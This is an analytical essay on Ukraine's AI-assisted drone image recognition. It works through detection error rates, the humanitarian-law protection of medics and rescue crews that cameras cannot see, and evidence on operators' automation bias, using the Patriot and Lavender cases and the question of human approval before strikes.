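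| Arrangement | Vehicles reported | Vehicles missed | Wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| People examine 10,000 of the 50,000 images | 336 | 1,664 | 48 |
| People check the model's 2,360 alerts | 1,176 | 824 | 48 |
| People examine all 50,000 images | 1,680 | 320 | 240 |

When there are too few people to examine every image, adding the model more than triples the number of vehicles found, with no more wrong reports, and leaves less than a quarter of the images to look at. If there were enough people to examine everything, using the model as a filter would lose 504 vehicles that they would have found. Ukraine is clearly short of people to watch its drone video, so the first comparison applies.

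The weak point in this estimate is the assumption that operators accept only 5% of false alarms. If they accepted half, wrong reports would rise from 48 to 480, ten times as many as people working alone would produce. There would still be fewer mistakes in total than without the model (1,304 against 1,712), but in that total, a missed truck counts the same as an attack on the wrong vehicle.

A member of the Maven team told Manson that an algorithm would have prevented a 2011 case of American forces firing on their own side, because it could have recognised patterns that the people involved missed. "The machine can't be worse than a human," he said. Maven's record in snow shows that this claim is too strong. A Google engineer who had opposed the company's work on Maven objected that people always say such software will save lives but don't specify how. Kraus answers that the software can spot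 civilians and warning signs faster than people do, but considers the net effect on civilian deaths unclear, partly because more efficient targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes. If the share of strikes on wrong targets fell from 4% to 2% while the number of strikes rose from 100 to 300, wrong strikes would increase from four to six.

### Measuring the mistakes

The ministry could use footage it already has to test whether AI sorting helps. It would give the same random selection of recent flights, including many with no alerts, to analysts working alone, to the model alone, and to analysts working with the model. Separate annotators would establish the correct answers without a time limit, using later flights over the same ground to help. The results would have to count each vehicle once and list misses, false alarms per hour of video and wrong labels by category, season and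 type of camera.

Misses are the hardest errors to count because no alert draws attention to them, but the ministry can estimate them from a random sample. In the example, 600 of the 47,640 images without an alert show a vehicle. A reviewer who checked 5,000 of the 47,640, chosen at random, would find about 63 that show a vehicle. From that, the ministry could estimate that the day's misses numbered between 450 and 750. Consecutive frames from a few flights would not give a reliable estimate, for the same reason that 1,000 frames of 20 vehicles make a weak test.

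The ministry could also compare the verified strike videos that Averre describes with the original labels to see how often the labels were wrong. But these videos cover only targets that somebody decided to attack. They include few of the false alarms that operators rejected, so precision calculated from them would be too high, and the ministry could not use them to calculate recall because they show no vehicle that both the model and the operators missed.

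The United States has a partial precedent for reporting results in a fixed form. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of Maven, has created formal criteria for evaluating image models and a standard "model card", a short document describing a model. When the article was published, the agency had accredited two models, one of them Maven's own. Britain is considering using the Avengers Labs data for target identification, a defence source told Janes (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). Ukraine's partners have reason to ask for similar reporting, because an army that wants to rely on models trained on this data needs to know their false alarm rate as well as the 70%.

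## Combat unit or rescue crew

The error rates so far assume that a longer or closer look could reveal the right answer. That holds for Kurier's first pair, because a sharper picture can distinguish a tank from a truck even when it is parked. It often fails for combat units and rescue crews. Two groups of four soldiers can look the same from the air even though the law allows an attack on one and forbids it on the other. They differ in the job their commander has given them and in what they are doing at that moment.

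*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, makes a similar distinction. Radars and warships are military targets by nature, whereas other objects become targets only through their purpose or use, which depends on context. A delivery van, for example, becomes a target only if soldiers use it for the war. The paper adds that people's status can change rapidly before a strike. It covers weapons that select their own targets and leaves out software that only supports human decisions, such as Avengers, but a soldier's status can change just as fast when a person is watching the screen.

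### The people and vehicles the law protects

Two treaties contain most of the rules. The 1949 *Geneva Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded*, or First Geneva Convention, covers wounded soldiers and army medical services. The 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, or Additional Protocol I, adds rules on civilians, civil defence and the planning of attacks. Ukraine and Russia are parties to both. The table lists the main conditions and the articles that contain them.

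| Who or what | Condition for protection | First Convention | Protocol I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wounded or sick soldiers | They refrain from hostile acts | 12 | 8, 10, 41 |
| Full-time army medics | They do only medical work | 24 | 8 |
| Soldiers with extra training as stretcher-bearers | They are doing that work when they meet the enemy | 25 | none |
| Military ambulances | They serve only as medical transport | 35 | 8, 21 |
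| Civilian medics | A party to the war has assigned them only to medical work | none | 8, 15 |
| Civilian rescue workers and firefighters | They belong to a civil defence organisation or answer the authorities' call for help | none | 61, 62 |
| Soldiers assigned to civil defence | Permanent assignment, no other military duties, visible sign, light weapons, own country only | none | 67 |
| Soldiers who surrender | They show it clearly, commit no hostile act and don't try to escape | none | 41 |

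A camera can record few of these conditions. A platoon medic who also fights as a rifleman does not do "only medical work", but he looks the same as one who does. Location can matter too. A Russian army unit with a permanent civil defence assignment meets the "own country" condition of Article 67 when it digs people out of a collapsed building in Belgorod, a Russian city near the border, but not when it does the same work in occupied Donetsk, which is Ukrainian territory, although the pictures could be identical.

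### The emblem, and how protection ends

A red cross or red crescent on a white ground shows the enemy that a person, vehicle or building belongs to a medical service. Civil defence workers use a blue triangle on an orange ground. Legal protection does not depend on displaying these signs. Article 35 of the First Convention protects transports of the wounded without mentioning an emblem. Under Article 39, the military authority directs the emblem's display, and Article 42 requires armies to make the emblems on medical units visible to enemy forces only as far as military considerations permit. A commander can therefore have an ambulance painted green without losing its legal protection. In practice, though, the enemy can hardly spare a vehicle they don't recognise as an ambulance. Under Article 23 of the Protocol, the protection of medical ships works only if others can recognise them.

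An emblem doesn't prove medical use either. Article 38 of the Protocol prohibits misuse, but a drone operator can't tell from the roof of a van whether its crew obeys. If software detects a red cross, that is still a strong reason to stop and check. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that a unit isn't medical, because the law lets medical units go unmarked.

Medical units can lose their protection if they are used to harm the enemy outside their humanitarian work. Even then, Article 21 of the First Geneva Convention requires a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and protection ends only if the unit ignores it. The article does not specify how a drone crew should give the warning.

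A medical unit doesn't lose its protection just because it has weapons. Under Article 22, medics may carry arms to defend themselves and their patients, sentries may guard them, and the unit may hold rifles taken from the wounded. A model that learned to label any group with rifles as a combat unit would therefore mislabel some lawful medical units. An ambulance that delivers shells to a gun crew can lose its protection, but a picture of men loading crates into it doesn't show whether the crates hold shells or bandages.

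### Doubt and the duty to verify

If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of the Protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Under Article 52, if there is doubt whether an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is helping the enemy's military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't.

Neither presumption gives an army medic much protection, because a soldier with a stretcher is not a civilian and an armoured vehicle doesn't normally serve civilian purposes. The Protocol has no rule that a soldier must be presumed to be a medic in case of doubt. His safety depends mainly on Article 57, which obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and has no special protection, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. Article 41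 prohibits attacks on anyone who is recognisably out of the fight, or whom the attacker should have recognised as such in the circumstances, so an operator who never looked can't rely on not having known.

How much checking is feasible depends on the equipment. A gun crew with only a set of coordinates can verify very little. An operator in Vezha may have a second drone over the same field and video of the past hour, so the operator can check more and arguably has a greater duty to do so.

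No article defines how much doubt is too much. The ICRC writes that the legal definitions of combatants and military objectives can't be reduced entirely to a formula. A score of 0.95 for "combat unit" doesn't show whether anyone in the picture is wounded, surrendering or on medical duty.

### Five hard cases

If a drone image of two soldiers carrying a stretcher across a field is sharp enough, it shows people walking in step with a long object between them, and in a thermal image the object may be as warm as a body. But the bearers' legal protection depends on facts about them that the image can't show. Full-time medics are protected at all times, and trained auxiliaries are protected while they carry the wounded. Two riflemen who pick up a friend fall under neither rule. However, Article 8 of the Protocol also recognises people whom a party assigns to medical work for a limited period,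 and it doesn't require special training. On a generous reading, a commander could therefore assign riflemen to carry stretchers for as little as an hour.

The man on the stretcher is wounded, so Article 12 of the First Convention protects him whoever is carrying him. A grenade dropped on the bearers will probably hit him too. The rule against excessive incidental harm in Article 57 mentions only civilians and civilian objects, so its wording doesn't settle how an attacker should weigh his life against a military gain. Earlier footage can at least show that the stretcher holds a casualty rather than a crate of ammunition, for example if an explosion knocked a man down and two others then lifted him.

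An unmarked armoured ambulance is harder to identify, because it may have the same hull as a troop carrier. A single image may not distinguish the two, but an hour of video might show the vehicle driving forward empty and returning to a building where people unload stretchers. A troop carrier more often goes forward full and comes back empty, except when it also brings back the soldiers being relieved. To tell them apart, an operator would need to see the doors open at one end of the journey, or have a report that the building is an aid station. If the attacker strikes without knowing that the vehicle is an ambulance, the legal question is whether he did everything feasible to find out.

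A recovery vehicle towing a damaged tank is unusually easy to identify in a drone image because the crane or winch, the cable and the tank are all large and distinctive. The law does not protect the crew for rescuing a tank. Its members are combatants, and the tank may return to combat, so the vehicle contributes to military action, as Article 52 of the Protocol requires of a target. Article 61 protects "rescue" only as humanitarian work for the civilian population. A wounded tank driver inside the vehicle would have protection of his own, but an overhead camera would not see him.

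Ukrainian units use ground robots mostly for supplies and evacuation, but also for engineering work, fire support and explosive attacks, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Robot Medics of Ukraine's Frontline* (2025). Under Article 8 of the Protocol, a medical transport can be temporary, but it must serve only medical purposes throughout the period in question. A robot that takes ammunition forward and brings a wounded man back is an ordinary target on the way out. On the way back, it seems to meet the definition if its unit has set aside the return trip for evacuation alone.

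Thermal video helps distinguish a wounded man from cargo, since he is warmer than a crate, and the units avoid driving robots by day anyway. But a thermal blanket could hide him, and there is no driver or medic beside him whose behaviour would show what the robot is being used for. An operator who has seen only the outward journey may pass the robot on as a target after it has begun evacuating a casualty.

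The last example is a crew that has laid down its rifles. In a picture, its members have no weapons in their hands, but neither do soldiers who are digging, eating or loading a truck. Article 41 requires a clear expression of the intention to surrender. Video can show this, for instance if the soldiers drop their rifles, raise their hands and walk towards the drone. If one of them then runs for the trees, he may lose his protection within seconds. A model with only Kurier's two categories would misclassify surrendering soldiers either way, because they are neither a combat unit nor a rescue crew.

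### Why ambulances drive without the red cross

Colonel Kostiantyn Humeniuk, chief surgeon of Ukraine's Medical Forces, told Small Wars Journal in the summer of 2025 that it was practically impossible to bring a wounded soldier off the battlefield in an armoured vehicle, "medical or otherwise". Drones caused almost all the injuries his service saw. Doctors could no longer treat badly injured soldiers within the "golden hour", when treatment is most likely to save them, and many soldiers lost limbs because tourniquets stayed on too long. Robots had recently fetched three wounded men who had been stuck near the front for more than a month.

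The robots partly solve the problem. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade said his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one through an operator's mistake and one to an attack drone. He did not say how many of those missions were evacuations.

These accounts show that vehicles carrying the wounded face the same drones as everything else on the road, but not whether the Russian pilots knew what they were attacking. That matters for the emblem, because marking an ambulance helps if the pilot would spare it once he recognised it, but puts it in more danger if he wouldn't.

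Some invented numbers illustrate a crew's choice of whether to mark its ambulance with a large red cross. In 100 trips, enemy drones spot an unmarked ambulance 20 times and attack it each time. The cross makes the ambulance easier to see, so they spot a marked one 30 times. If half the pilots respect the emblem, the marked ambulance is attacked 15 times and the crew is safer with the cross. If only a fifth respect it, there are 24 attacks and the crew is safer without it. The risk is equal when a third of pilots respect the emblem. Crews that have lost colleagues in marked vehicles will tend to assume that few pilots do, whatever the real share is.

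Ukrainian software would be classifying images of Russian rescue crews, who must also decide whether to display their markings where Ukrainian drone pilots can see them. If they remove their markings too, software that relies on emblems will not recognise them as rescuers. The main clue left is then the crews' behaviour, which takes longer to observe.

### Nineteen correct labels out of 68

Suppose drones film 1,000 groups of people, of which 20 are rescue crews and 980 are combat units, and a model making Kurier's distinction labels 95% of each kind correctly.

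| The group is | Label "combat unit" | Label "rescue crew" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A combat unit | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| A rescue crew | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 932 | 68 | 1,000 |

The "combat unit" label is right 99.9% of the time, but the "rescue crew" label is right in only 19 of 68 cases, or 28%. This is because combat units are so much more common that the 5% mislabeled as rescue crews outnumber the actual crews. An operator who checks the 68 groups will find soldiers without any wounded in 49 of them. After a few such shifts, he may stop taking the label seriously. If he ignores it, he has to spot all 20 rescue crews himself, including the 19 that were labeled correctly.

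The rescue crew mislabelled as a combat unit is hard to find afterwards. A reviewer who checked a random 100 of the 932 "combat unit" labels would have about an 11% chance of including it.

For the "rescue crew" label to be right nine times out of ten, the model could mislabel only about 2 of the 980 combat units as rescue crews, which would mean 99.8% accuracy on combat units instead of 95%. On a road to a field hospital, where perhaps 200 of 1,000 groups are rescue crews, the original model's "rescue crew" label would be right 83% of the time.

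The rescue label is right only 28% of the time, which makes it a poor basis for a final decision, but it can still be a reason to watch a group for another two minutes before anyone attacks. Watching all 68 groups given this label takes 136 minutes and covers 19 of the 20 rescue crews. Some combat units may escape during the extra two minutes. But a wrong "combat unit" label can get a medic and his patient killed, so it is reasonable to accept many false rescue alerts to avoid one such mistake.

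The assumed 95% is probably too high. It would also be difficult to measure, because in most of the hard cases an annotator couldn't tell from the frame what the group was.

### What Ukrainian officials say the software recognises

No official Ukrainian description of the system mentions rescue crews. The Defence Ministry's announcement of August 2026, which InternetUA reprinted, lists enemy positions, weapons and military equipment. The English news report *AI saves Defense Forces analysts up to 90% of their time* and the ministry's account of Myronenko's 2025 speech both list positions and equipment.

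The closest statement to Kurier's claim is in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, from the state outlet UNITED24 Media. It lists vehicles, troop movements, artillery positions and "battlefield behavior patterns" among the things the AI learns to recognise. Carrying a stretcher is a behaviour pattern, so a model might in principle learn it. But the article describes training, and recognising a movement is not enough to decide that the people making it are a rescue crew.

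The claim that Ukrainian servers sort combat units from rescue crews has no official support. An army may have reasons not to publish everything its software can do, but a program that identifies medics to protect them from attack would be good publicity for a ministry that stresses human control over strikes, so it would be odd not to mention it.

The phrase "rescue crew" may come from translation. The German verb *bergen* can mean rescuing people or salvaging vehicles, and a *Bergepanzer* is an armoured recovery vehicle. If Kurier's source was talking about recovery vehicles, the software would have the ordinary task of distinguishing vehicles by shape and equipment, much like telling a tank from a truck. The legal meaning would be almost the opposite, because the "rescue crew" would be a lawful target.

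### The Red Cross's position and the case for alerts

In April 2025, the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* accepted AI that helps soldiers decide, on the condition that a person judges whether each attack is lawful, using all the information reasonably available. The ICRC fears that this person will become a "rubber stamp" who attacks based on the software's output alone. It also warns that mistakes can grow when several programs contribute to one decision. If a model labels a stretcher party "infantry" and a second program ranks targets by the number of soldiers, the second program cannot correct the label.

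Several of its recommendations apply directly to Kurier's pair. Armed forces should use a system only for tasks and settings in which they have rigorously tested it. Tests should include realistic civilian behaviour, and the data should cover how civilians move. The published list of targets in Avengers Labs does not include rescue crews. Unless the ministry has tested its models on them without saying so, the ICRC's standard would rule out treating an "infantry" label as evidence that no rescuers are present. The ICRC's shorter *Frequently asked questions* lists unreliability and excessive trust as the main risks of these systems.

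Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) is more pessimistic. It predicts that the protection of civilians will weaken gradually as states accept less human judgement and replace legal assessment with probabilities. The 99.9% in the example shows how that could happen. A commander who hears that the "combat unit" label is almost never wrong may see little reason to verify the next one, even though Article 57 obliges him to look for the remaining 0.1%.

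A counterargument is that people also miss protected persons, especially when they are tired. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence makes this argument about equipment. Maven's software found a shepherd in under a second after an analyst had needed 40 seconds, which suggests that the argument can hold for people too. The ICRC itself proposes tools that would recognise protective emblems, or track civilians' movements and alert soldiers to their presence.

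Such a tool avoids much of the difficulty with Kurier's pair because it doesn't have to determine anyone's legal status. It only has to find something visible, such as a red cross on a roof, a person lying still or two people with a long object between them, and an operator then interprets it. Suppose operators without alerts notice 12 of the 20 rescue crews in the example. With alerts on 19 of them, they might recognise 16 after a second look. The alerts would keep four more crews safe but lead to 49 unnecessary checks. The gain would shrink if operators began to treat every group without an alert as cleared for attack.

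Deception is harder to solve. If Russian soldiers learned that carrying a stretcher stops Ukrainian drones from attacking, some might use one to carry ammunition. Article 37 of the Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to be wounded, but soldiers may still be tempted to try such tricks. An alert that only prompts the operator to look more closely is less vulnerable to this than an automatic rule against attacking, because the operator can keep watching until somebody unloads the stretcher.

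## How far operators rely on the machine's label

An alert helps only if the operator then takes a closer look at the image. Some operators accept wrong labels without checking them, and others reject correct ones. Researchers have studied both habits in aviation and medicine for decades, and a few recent experiments cover military identification. The public evidence on Ukrainian operators is mostly remarks to journalists.

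### Automation bias and three things it resembles

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies. For example, an alert might label an object "tank" where the DELTA map already shows a destroyed tank and the thermal image shows no warm engine. An operator who sees all this and still publishes a new target is showing automation bias.

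Another operator has stopped opening the thermal image because the last 200 labels were right, so he misses contrary evidence rather than overruling it. Researchers use the term "complacency" for this inattention after a long period of good performance. The result on the map is the same, but the remedy differs, since this operator would probably reject the label if something made him look at the image.

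Accepting a label without checking it can also be reasonable. It depends on the probability p that the label is right, the benefit b of accepting a right label and the harm c of accepting a wrong one. The operator gains b with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so trust is justified if:

p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong map entry does as much harm as a right one does good, a label is worth using when it is right more than half the time. If a mistaken strike does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, as could easily be the case near houses, the label has to be right more than 95% of the time. Operators can therefore have good reason to rely on a label for mapping but not for an attack.

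The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an aid's advice despite evidence that the aid is more reliable. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Telling the crew to distrust the machine would not have prevented this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

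### The unmarked part of the picture

When an alert flashes in Vezha, the operator looks at that feed instead of the other 29 on his screen. A box around an object in the feed would draw his attention to that object and away from the tree line beside it.

The label affects what the operator looks for. If the software labels a BMP-2 "tank", he may check for tracks and a turret and accept the label, although a BMP-2 also has both. If the box around the vehicle had no label, he would have to work out the type himself and might notice the smaller gun. Yurii Myronenko of the Defence Ministry told UNITED24 Media that AI detects a target and recommends engaging it, while the operator decides. A recommendation puts more pressure on the operator than a label alone, because he has to find a reason to reject it rather than a reason to attack.

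Researchers divide the mistakes people make when relying on automation into errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no alert appeared. Omissions are harder to catch because when the software misses a vehicle, the operator has no label to check.

Searching for vehicles the model missed also yields little. In the invented example of 50,000 images, about one in 79 images without an alert shows a vehicle, so an analyst who spends ten seconds on each image would need about 13 minutes to find one. An operator with a queue of alerts has good reason to skip this search, so skipping it isn't necessarily a sign of bias. But if the model regularly misses vehicles under nets, a unit that checks only alerts will miss them too.

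Better software can make people less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly and the operator catches eight of the ten mistakes, missing two. An improved model labels 98 correctly, but the operator now catches only one mistake in four, missing an average of 1.5. The improved model makes 80% fewer mistakes, but the operator misses only 25% fewer.

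### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn tested how about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and France, respond to such advice. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds and some features partly or completely hidden.

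In most rounds, a "team member" then suggested an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether this team member was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether its suggestion was right.

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answer after its advice. Their estimated probability of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they understand. Participants who were better at the task changed their answers less often after AI advice, 18% of the time if they got every practice round right and over 25% if they got none right.

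These figures include every changed answer, whether the participant switched from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Participants also averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, so it was sensible for them to listen to a system that had been extensively tested. The study is therefore better evidence about who follows AI advice than about who is misled by it.

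### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. This time they separated good advice from bad and used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

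| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimate for rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, share of rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public understate how much bad advice sways people, because with only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. If the practice scores are a rough guide to how many first answers were right, cadets gave up about 11% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public about 35%.

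The last row is probably misleading. The paper interprets it as strong evidence that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. It describes counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which should be about half of all rounds with AI advice. But the public's total is 1,592 rounds, close to the 1,560 expected for all rounds with AI advice (five easier rounds for each of 702 people, with advice in four of the nine conditions). The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, many of the "rejections" came from people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

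The difference between cadets and the public is more reliable. It remained after the researchers accounted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex. Training may explain it, but so may the kind of person who gets into West Point, and the researchers do not claim to have settled this. The two surveys were also three years apart.

### From a survey to a command post

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of lay participants by arguing that relatively junior personnel do this work and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from the public. The West Point results are evidence against that assumption, because the cadets did better at the task and followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The public's rates are therefore probably too high for trained Ukrainian analysts.

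Other features of the experiments probably make the rates too low. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator in Vezha usually sees the alert first and may never form his own opinion. The participants also didn't have time to become complacent. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey, and the advice was correct about half the time. An operator may work eight-hour shifts night after night with a model that is mostly reliable.

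The West Point study also did not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. This is its most serious limitation for drone video, where the hardest problem is a vehicle that triggers no alert.

Experience may not protect people against both kinds of error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes a mammogram study in which less experienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow an AI's recommendation. It also cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. By analogy, a veteran operator might dismiss a false alarm on a haystack but overlook a truck that the software didn't mark.

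### Patriot in 2003 and Lavender in Gaza

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Its equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones also failed. According to Horowitz and Kahn, an error in an automated decision aid started a chain of human and machine failures, and the organisation's habit of defaulting to automated settings helped the chain continue.

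A Patriot crew that believes a missile is heading towards it has very little time to decide and may be killed if it waits. An analyst who sees a parked tank on a screen is usually under less pressure and can ask for another drone. The pilot of a strike drone in its last seconds of flight also has little time, though his own life is rarely at stake.

The Israeli army's Lavender system works with data about people, not drone images. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew that about 10% of the markings were wrong. The army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender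 a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds are probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say the army's use of Lavender depended on the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but each implies a different failure. If officers checked only that the target was a man, they could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a civilian man whose data resembled a militant's. If commanders accepted a known error rate, an officer who approved a wrong target might have been following procedure, and the problem would not be automation bias.

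The Patriot batteries' automated settings raise the same issue. Training operators to be sceptical achieves little if their unit's procedures make the machine's output the default or leave them no time to question it.

### What Ukrainian users say

Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), an October 2026 report for RFE/RL's Ukrainian service Radio Svoboda, quotes a person who calls the technology "super". He says you might not even see the target, but the AI detects it from a kilometre away and puts a square on it. The distance and the headline suggest that he means software on a strike drone, not Avengers.

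His praise is understandable, because software that marked only what he had already seen would be of little use. But he can't check the square if he can't see the target. This problem may be brief when the drone is flying towards the target. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that starts a kilometre away halves the distance in 18 seconds, which makes the object twice as many pixels wide. The pilot can then judge the label for himself if the video link still works and he examines the object instead of relying on the square.

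A pilot with the call sign Mex, who flies in the Kharkiv region, described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and said this would probably have been impossible without AI guidance (The Gaze, *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*). Kirichenko (2025) reports that AI raised the accuracy of drones that pilots steer by live video from 30–50% to around 80%. This is a good reason to trust the guidance, but it doesn't show that the label is right. If 10 of 100 attacks are aimed at mislabelled objects, drones would destroy four of those objects at a 40% hit rate and eight at 80%.

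James Andreasen describes experienced pilots steering the final approach by hand. This account is the best public evidence that Ukrainian operators don't simply accept the machine's label, but it comes from one observer and concerns pilots watching a single target closely.

Some systems make it easiest for the operator to agree with the software. On the Hornet, an American strike drone that Ukraine uses, the software analyses details such as a vehicle's size, black Russian military number plates and painted V or Z markings. It then ranks the targets and offers options, and the operator only has to confirm the suggested one, according to The Insider. To choose a different target, the operator has to notice it and decide that the ranking is wrong. Frontliner's *AI soldier* describes a similar arrangement for gun turrets, in which software flags potential targets and a person decides whether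 to fire.

Commanders may rely on a label without having seen the image. In *Дроны, "Дельта" и другие* (Легалов и Барышников, 2026), the American military analyst Rob Lee says that DELTA lets units understand the situation without constantly questioning their neighbours or watching the drone video separately. He considers this one of the system's strengths, and it does save a lot of time. But a company commander who sees a tank symbol on the map is trusting both the model and the operator who accepted its alert. The commander may assume that the operator checked the label carefully, while the operator may assume that someone will look again before a strike.

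All of this testimony was reported by journalists, officials or observers with an interest in the technology. Soldiers who dislike the software may be less willing to say so in public, and pilots cannot report wrong labels they never found out about.

### The missing rejection rate

The Defence Ministry has not published how often operators reject the model's labels or how often they are right to do so. The rejection rate alone would not show how well operators judge labels, because a careful operator should reject more labels from a poor model than from a good one. Combined with the model's precision, it would give the minimum number of mistakes operators made.

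In the invented example, 960 of 2,360 alerts a day are false alarms. If operators rejected 10% of the alerts (236), at least 724 false alarms would get onto the map, even if every rejection was correct. That would be strong evidence of overreliance. A better model might raise only 118 false alarms among the same number of alerts. If operators then rejected 20% of the alerts (472), they would discard at least 354 correct ones.

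The ministry probably has some of the data it needs to measure how far operators rely on the label, since they act on alerts in software that could record each decision. It would also need to know what the objects were, so reviewers would have to examine a random sample of accepted and rejected alerts without seeing the operators' decisions.

### Uncertainty on the screen

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends training, better design and better organisational processes to counter automation bias. A simple design change would be to show operators how uncertain a label is, for example by displaying "tank 67%, transport vehicle 24%" instead of "tank". This would remind them that the vehicle may not be a tank. The percentages would first have to match how often such labels are right, which raw confidence scores do not guarantee.

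The experiments give this idea limited support. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when it was still being tested. In the matched public sample, the rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Information about reliability therefore seems to help people who know how to use it. But the participants read a sentence about the adviser's testing, not a number for each picture, and an operator watching thirty feeds might soon stop reading the numbers.

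### Explanations an operator can check

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, told UNITED24 Media that explainable AI is essential because it allows a system to justify the course of action it proposes. An explanation can help if the operator can check it against the picture. For example, if the explanation is "black number plate, Z on the door", the operator can look for both, and a white plate would give him a reason to stop. An explanation such as "matches the features of a military vehicle" only repeats the label, so it gives him nothing specific to check.

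Kahn and colleagues, in the West Point paper, cite research showing that explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or demand a lot of thought, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs get users to question the output and verify it independently. Tsvok's remedy is therefore worth trying for wrong labels, but the ministry should test whether operators reject more of those labels when they see explanations. Explanations can't help with vehicles the machine misses, because those have no label to explain.

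An easier way to encourage independent checking is to show the box first and the label only after the operator has chosen a category. This follows the order used in the experiments, in which people answered before they received advice. It would add a few seconds per alert, so a unit might reserve it for alerts that could lead to a strike.

### Training and planted images

The West Point results are encouraging for training, but they don't show which part of a cadet's education helps. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a middling knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answers, so an hour of instruction might turn a sceptic into someone who trusts the software too much. This is only a possibility, because the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. Practice on the software's mistakes, such as BMP-2s labelled "tank" in snow, would probably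 be more useful than general lessons about AI.

Planted test images would show whether any of these remedies work. Airport security uses this method, inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice. A Ukrainian unit could do the same with old drone footage in which reviewers have confirmed what each object is. Some images would carry a false alert, and others would show a vehicle with no alert. If operators accepted 20 of 100 planted false alerts, the unit could estimate that they accept 20% of false alerts, give or take about 8 percentage points.

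The images without an alert would be more valuable, because they would measure the errors of omission that the aircraft experiments left out. They might also keep operators searching, since a vehicle would turn up more often than once in 79 images. The main danger is that a planted tank ends up on the real map and a crew risks a drone to attack it. The software would have to remove each test image as soon as the operator decides, before anything reaches DELTA. The ministry has not announced any such tests.

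## The human decision between label and strike

An operator who accepts a wrong label puts a wrong point on the map, but the mistake harms nobody until someone attacks that point. Ukraine's declared safeguard is that a person always decides whether to attack, a rule militaries call "human in the loop". The Defence Ministry repeated this rule in August 2026. InternetUA reported that AI helps to find and identify targets and speeds up their assessment, but a person makes the final decision to strike.

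The ministry has not published what that person must do before deciding. Read literally, the rule allows a commander to press "approve" one second after a target appears. To catch mistakes, he needs time to look at the target, information that doesn't come from the model, and the authority to refuse. That authority may be weak, because units earn equipment points for verified hits and an operator who turns down a doubtful target earns none. Without a record of what the commander saw, nobody can check later whether he had good reason to approve.

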